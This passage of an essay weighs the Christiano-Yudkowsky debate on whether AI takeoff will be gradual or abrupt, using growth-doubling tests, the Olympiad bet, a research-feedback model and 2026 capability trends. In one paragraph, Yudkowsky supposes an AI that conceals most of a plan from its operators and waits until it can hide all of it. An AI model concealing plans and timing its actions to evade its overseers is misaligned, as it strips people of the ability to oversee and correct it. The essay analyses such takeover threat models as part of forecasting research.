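The argument became easier to check in 2018, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff speeds". His shorter post *arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The economy would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, and 100 percent to double in one. At its current rate, it takes more than twenty years to double.

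This has the measure and threshold that Hanson wanted from the Extropians, but not the date. It also sets an order of events, so it can distinguish the two sides whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2130.

The historical record mostly supports a slow takeoff. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first four took 1,000, 600, 200 and 100 years, and the time then fell to 40 years and eventually to 15 before rising again. No doubling in the list took less than a third as long as the one before it. A direct jump from doubling in 20 years to doubling in one would break this pattern badly. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for older cases in which output doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. He found one likely case around 9000 BC, when farming began. Output had probably not doubled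 in the 24,000 years before that, though records from the time are sparse.

Christiano's test has a flaw, because it measures the whole economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until late. Suppose AI initially produces 0.1 percent as much as everything else and grows at a constant rate, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first four-year doubling of total output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins about ten months before any four-year doubling has ended, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changes.

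In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky accepted the test provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would count as the first one-year doubling. He then predicted that no four-year doubling would come before it. On his main view, growth stays near 5 percent a year and "then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The two men therefore disagreed about something observable, although nobody would survive to observe it if Yudkowsky is right.

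Christiano later proposed a way around this. Yudkowsky could win early if, for example, output grew by 50 percent in a year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano admitted that the conditions were rather arbitrary and that Yudkowsky would have little chance of winning until the end was near.

Unlike Artym, neither man treated the answer as certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. After the debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered the probability that his four-year doubling would come first by about 4 points, to 69 percent.

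### Would a slightly worse AI have nearly as large an effect?

The premises of Christiano's main argument are that a weaker AI will come before a powerful one, because "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and that the weaker AI will have almost as large an effect. He thinks this pattern has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

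Yudkowsky mostly accepts the first premise and disputes the second. He argues that an earlier AI might contain 19 of the 20 ideas needed and still have almost no effect. He says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Most of the technology in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, already existed, but earlier programs were far weaker.

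His other examples are about the world the AI works in. He says people could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would save little time. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of a plan from its operators would have a reason to wait, and might act once it could hide all of it. Small improvements could therefore have no visible effect until the last one. This weakens Christiano's case for gradual growth in output, but the argument also requires that the regulators, customers and operators who delay useful AI have no power over dangerous AI.

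Much of the exchange concerned chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in design, but only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change can add many abilities at once. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that the step from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI since the 1950s would be about one year.

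Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements in those abilities unused, whereas AI companies search for anything that makes their products more useful. The post compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Sales then jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

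Yudkowsky answered that natural selection still led from chimpanzees to humans through a small number of genetic changes, so such routes exist. That is a fair inference, but it leaves open whether AI developers will find one all at once or only after less general systems have already changed the economy. The human case is a single event, and Christiano has a plausible explanation of why it might not repeat.

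When Yudkowsky mentioned AlphaGo, Christiano said that too few people had been working on Go programs to produce the intermediate steps. He also made a checkable prediction that there would be far fewer surprises like AlphaGo if investment in AI reached hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a question they disagreed on that events would soon settle. This was hard because, according to the Astral Codex Ten post, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as an ordinary good programmer earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI, but Christiano didn't expect those either.

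Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, for their bet. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) reports that Christiano saw a less than 8 percent chance of an AI being able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16 percent.

Even this small bet had unclear terms. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but the challenge he and Christiano took their definition from also required developers to make the AI's code public before the contest. In a clarification reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he meant an AI built before the contest.

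In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, according to Wei's description, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google also announced a gold-level result. A betting market on the question later resolved as "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

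Yudkowsky won, but this is weak evidence about takeoff. An AI winning gold was about twice as likely on his forecast as on Christiano's (0.16/0.08), so an observer who had trusted both equally should move from 50 to 67 percent in his favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. The gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study corresponded to a factor of 208, and closing it would take nearly eight independent wins of this size.

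Even two to one may be too generous. Christiano wrote that he had thought about the question only briefly, that he had never worked in the field, and that observers could reasonably decide not to update much. The forecast also depended on how many Olympiad problems happen to suit a machine, since a gold medal may require only four or five correct solutions out of six. OpenAI's model solved five and failed on the one that was hardest by the rule Christiano had set in advance. He had said he would update less in that case.

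Christiano also said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a loss would suggest progress depended more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily making models larger. But Wei wrote that OpenAI had not used a narrow method made for the task. A gradualist can therefore read the medal as another product of general progress in language models that came sooner than Christiano expected. Christiano had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated proof.

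### How strong does the feedback have to be?

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that once an AI improves itself, the process should either peter out quickly or explode. He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to have exactly the strength needed for gradual progress, a narrow range he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". Christiano later answered that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work so smoothly. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows exponentially if the figure is 1.001.

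He is right about the pile. After 10,000 generations, one neutron has almost no successors in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. But the difference is dramatic to people nearby only because the generations are short. Ten thousand generations take ten seconds if each lasts a millisecond, but would take more than 800 years if each lasted a month.

A simple model makes it possible to separate the strength of the feedback from its speed. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it. Suppose that

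*A* = *E*^*r*,

so that doubling the total effort multiplies quality by 2^*r*. If AIs do all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to the quality of the software:

d*E*/d*t* = *cE*^*r*,

where *c* sets the pace. Each doubling of *E* then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
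|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 times | 11.7 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 times | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |

Doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. Above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 7.7 years for *r* = 1.2. So Yudkowsky is correct that steady exponential growth forever requires *r* to equal exactly 1. But over ten doublings, which multiply the effort about a thousandfold, any value from 0.95 to 1.05 gives nearly the same result as 1, so growth can stay close to exponential over a wider range of *r* than he suggested.

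The table also shows that whether a takeoff is abrupt depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on *r*. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, ten doublings take nearly six years, which would give governments time to react. If the first doubling takes a month, ten take less than six months. Even with *r* at 0.8, ten doublings would take only 20 months if the first took a month.

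Researchers have tried to estimate *r* from the history of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a middle estimate of 1.2 for AI software and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top. The estimates therefore don't establish whether *r* is above or below 1, and a value measured while humans did most of the research might not hold once AIs do it.

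Computing power is another problem. An AI researcher who thinks faster still has to run experiments, and those need chips. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the amount of computing, both equal to 1 today. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula such as

*F* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *F* is the rate of research and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited thinking with the same chips can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −1 the limit is 2, and for ρ = −0.2 it is 32. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no limit.

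Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the staff and computing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily thinking could replace computing. The same data gave opposite results in two versions of their model. In one, thinking could replace computing fairly easily. In the other, which takes into account that experiments on the largest models need more and more computing, it could not. The sample is also small for predicting what would happen with a million times as much thinking per chip.

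Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he didn't believe any mathematics could quantitatively predict the course of a hard takeoff, because sudden insights and new supplies of hardware would make it irregular. If he was right, the model can neither rule out his scenario nor provide the strong argument for it that Hanson asked for.

### What the measurements of AI show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. An Epoch analysis from September 2026 puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the faster pace stayed about the same for two years.

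Gradualists can cite those two steady years, when AI systems were helping with more and more of the work of building their successors, while people who expect an abrupt takeoff can cite the near-doubling. Epoch's analysts found the date of the change by looking at the data, so the break needs stronger statistical support than it would if someone had predicted it for April 2024. Yudkowsky expects smooth curves right up to the threshold, so a steady index isn't evidence against his view.

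METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. Doubling every 89 days produces about 17-fold growth in a year, while doubling every four months produces eightfold growth.

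More data did not settle which figure was right, because the models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If horizons had started to rise explosively that summer, the chart could not have shown it.

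The most dramatic gains have been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best score by a leading model was 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and helps it manage its memory.

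This looks like the kind of surprise Christiano expected to become rare, since by 2026 the largest technology companies were investing in AI on the scale he had in mind. But nobody could work on ARC-AGI-3 scores before the test existed, so a gradualist can answer that this measure was neglected, as Go had been. That answer is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if gradualists had said before March that scores on new tests didn't count.

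The scale also matters, because a percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so even steady improvement in ability tends to produce a sudden rise in the middle. Statisticians often remove this effect by converting percentages to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. On this scale, ability rose by about one unit a month both from March to July and from July to September. With the other harness, the rise after July would be nearly six units a month. The test can therefore show either a steady climb or a sharp acceleration, depending on the harness, which is software outside the model.

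Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. If the figures are roughly right, Christiano was correct that there would be a stage at which AI was useful for improving AI but couldn't do all of the work. He had said this stage would come "before" the final one, and Yudkowsky complained that he meant five years before, not five days. The stage has already lasted longer than five days, but nobody knows whether it will last five years.

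People still extrapolate from these trends. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers, according to which some tentative extrapolations have AI automating, by the middle of 2028, research projects that now take months. Such a date doesn't settle whether a faster AI researcher would then produce a takeoff in weeks or in decades, because that depends on *r*, the supply of chips and how long each round of research takes.

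### Which forecasts came before the facts?

In December 2008, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his theory ruled out. In one, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then a little beyond, without the AI ever understanding its own design well enough to start an intelligence explosion. He thought it was possible but unlikely that programmers would bring an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, and wrote that this would count against him to some degree.

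The two sides disagreed about this forecast before anyone knew the answer, and the evidence so far goes somewhat against Yudkowsky. For more than a decade, most progress has come from researchers and larger computers, and the resulting systems have become very capable at many tasks without a foom. He has since acknowledged that AI based on deep learning became general faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied. But the part of the forecast that he called forbidden concerns AI beyond the level of very smart humans, and people disagree about whether any system has passed that level in all areas.

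Some evidence also counts against Hanson's side. He thought the most likely route to human-level machines was to copy human brains into computers, but AI research has moved much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky took Hanson's picture of AI without brain copying to be one in which many specialised AIs trade skills and none is more capable than one person, though he admitted he might have it wrong. Yudkowsky ruled out that picture because he thought human-like skill in one field requires machinery that also works in others. The leading systems of 2026 are general, so Yudkowsky did better on this point.

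None of these results settles whether takeoff will be abrupt or gradual. Someone who was wrong about brain copying or the first decades of AI could still be right about how fast takeoff will be. Only Christiano's forecast directly addresses that speed, and it remains untested because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one.

Both sides have also explained many results after the fact. In the comments on the 2021 exchange, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have said beforehand which score on that measure would make a model useful, since a score of 0.90 might be nearly worthless and 0.80 valuable. Yudkowsky called the appeal to the smooth curve a shell game, arguing that people care about what the models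 can do and that those abilities had appeared in jumps.

His complaint was fair, since Barnett's trend hadn't shown when a program would start writing usable essays. But the same complaint applies to anyone who picks out a jump afterwards and calls it a prediction of abruptness. Christiano offered to make gradualist forecasts about whatever Yudkowsky thought mattered, such as the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or its score on any existing test. Christiano said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose anything to measure.
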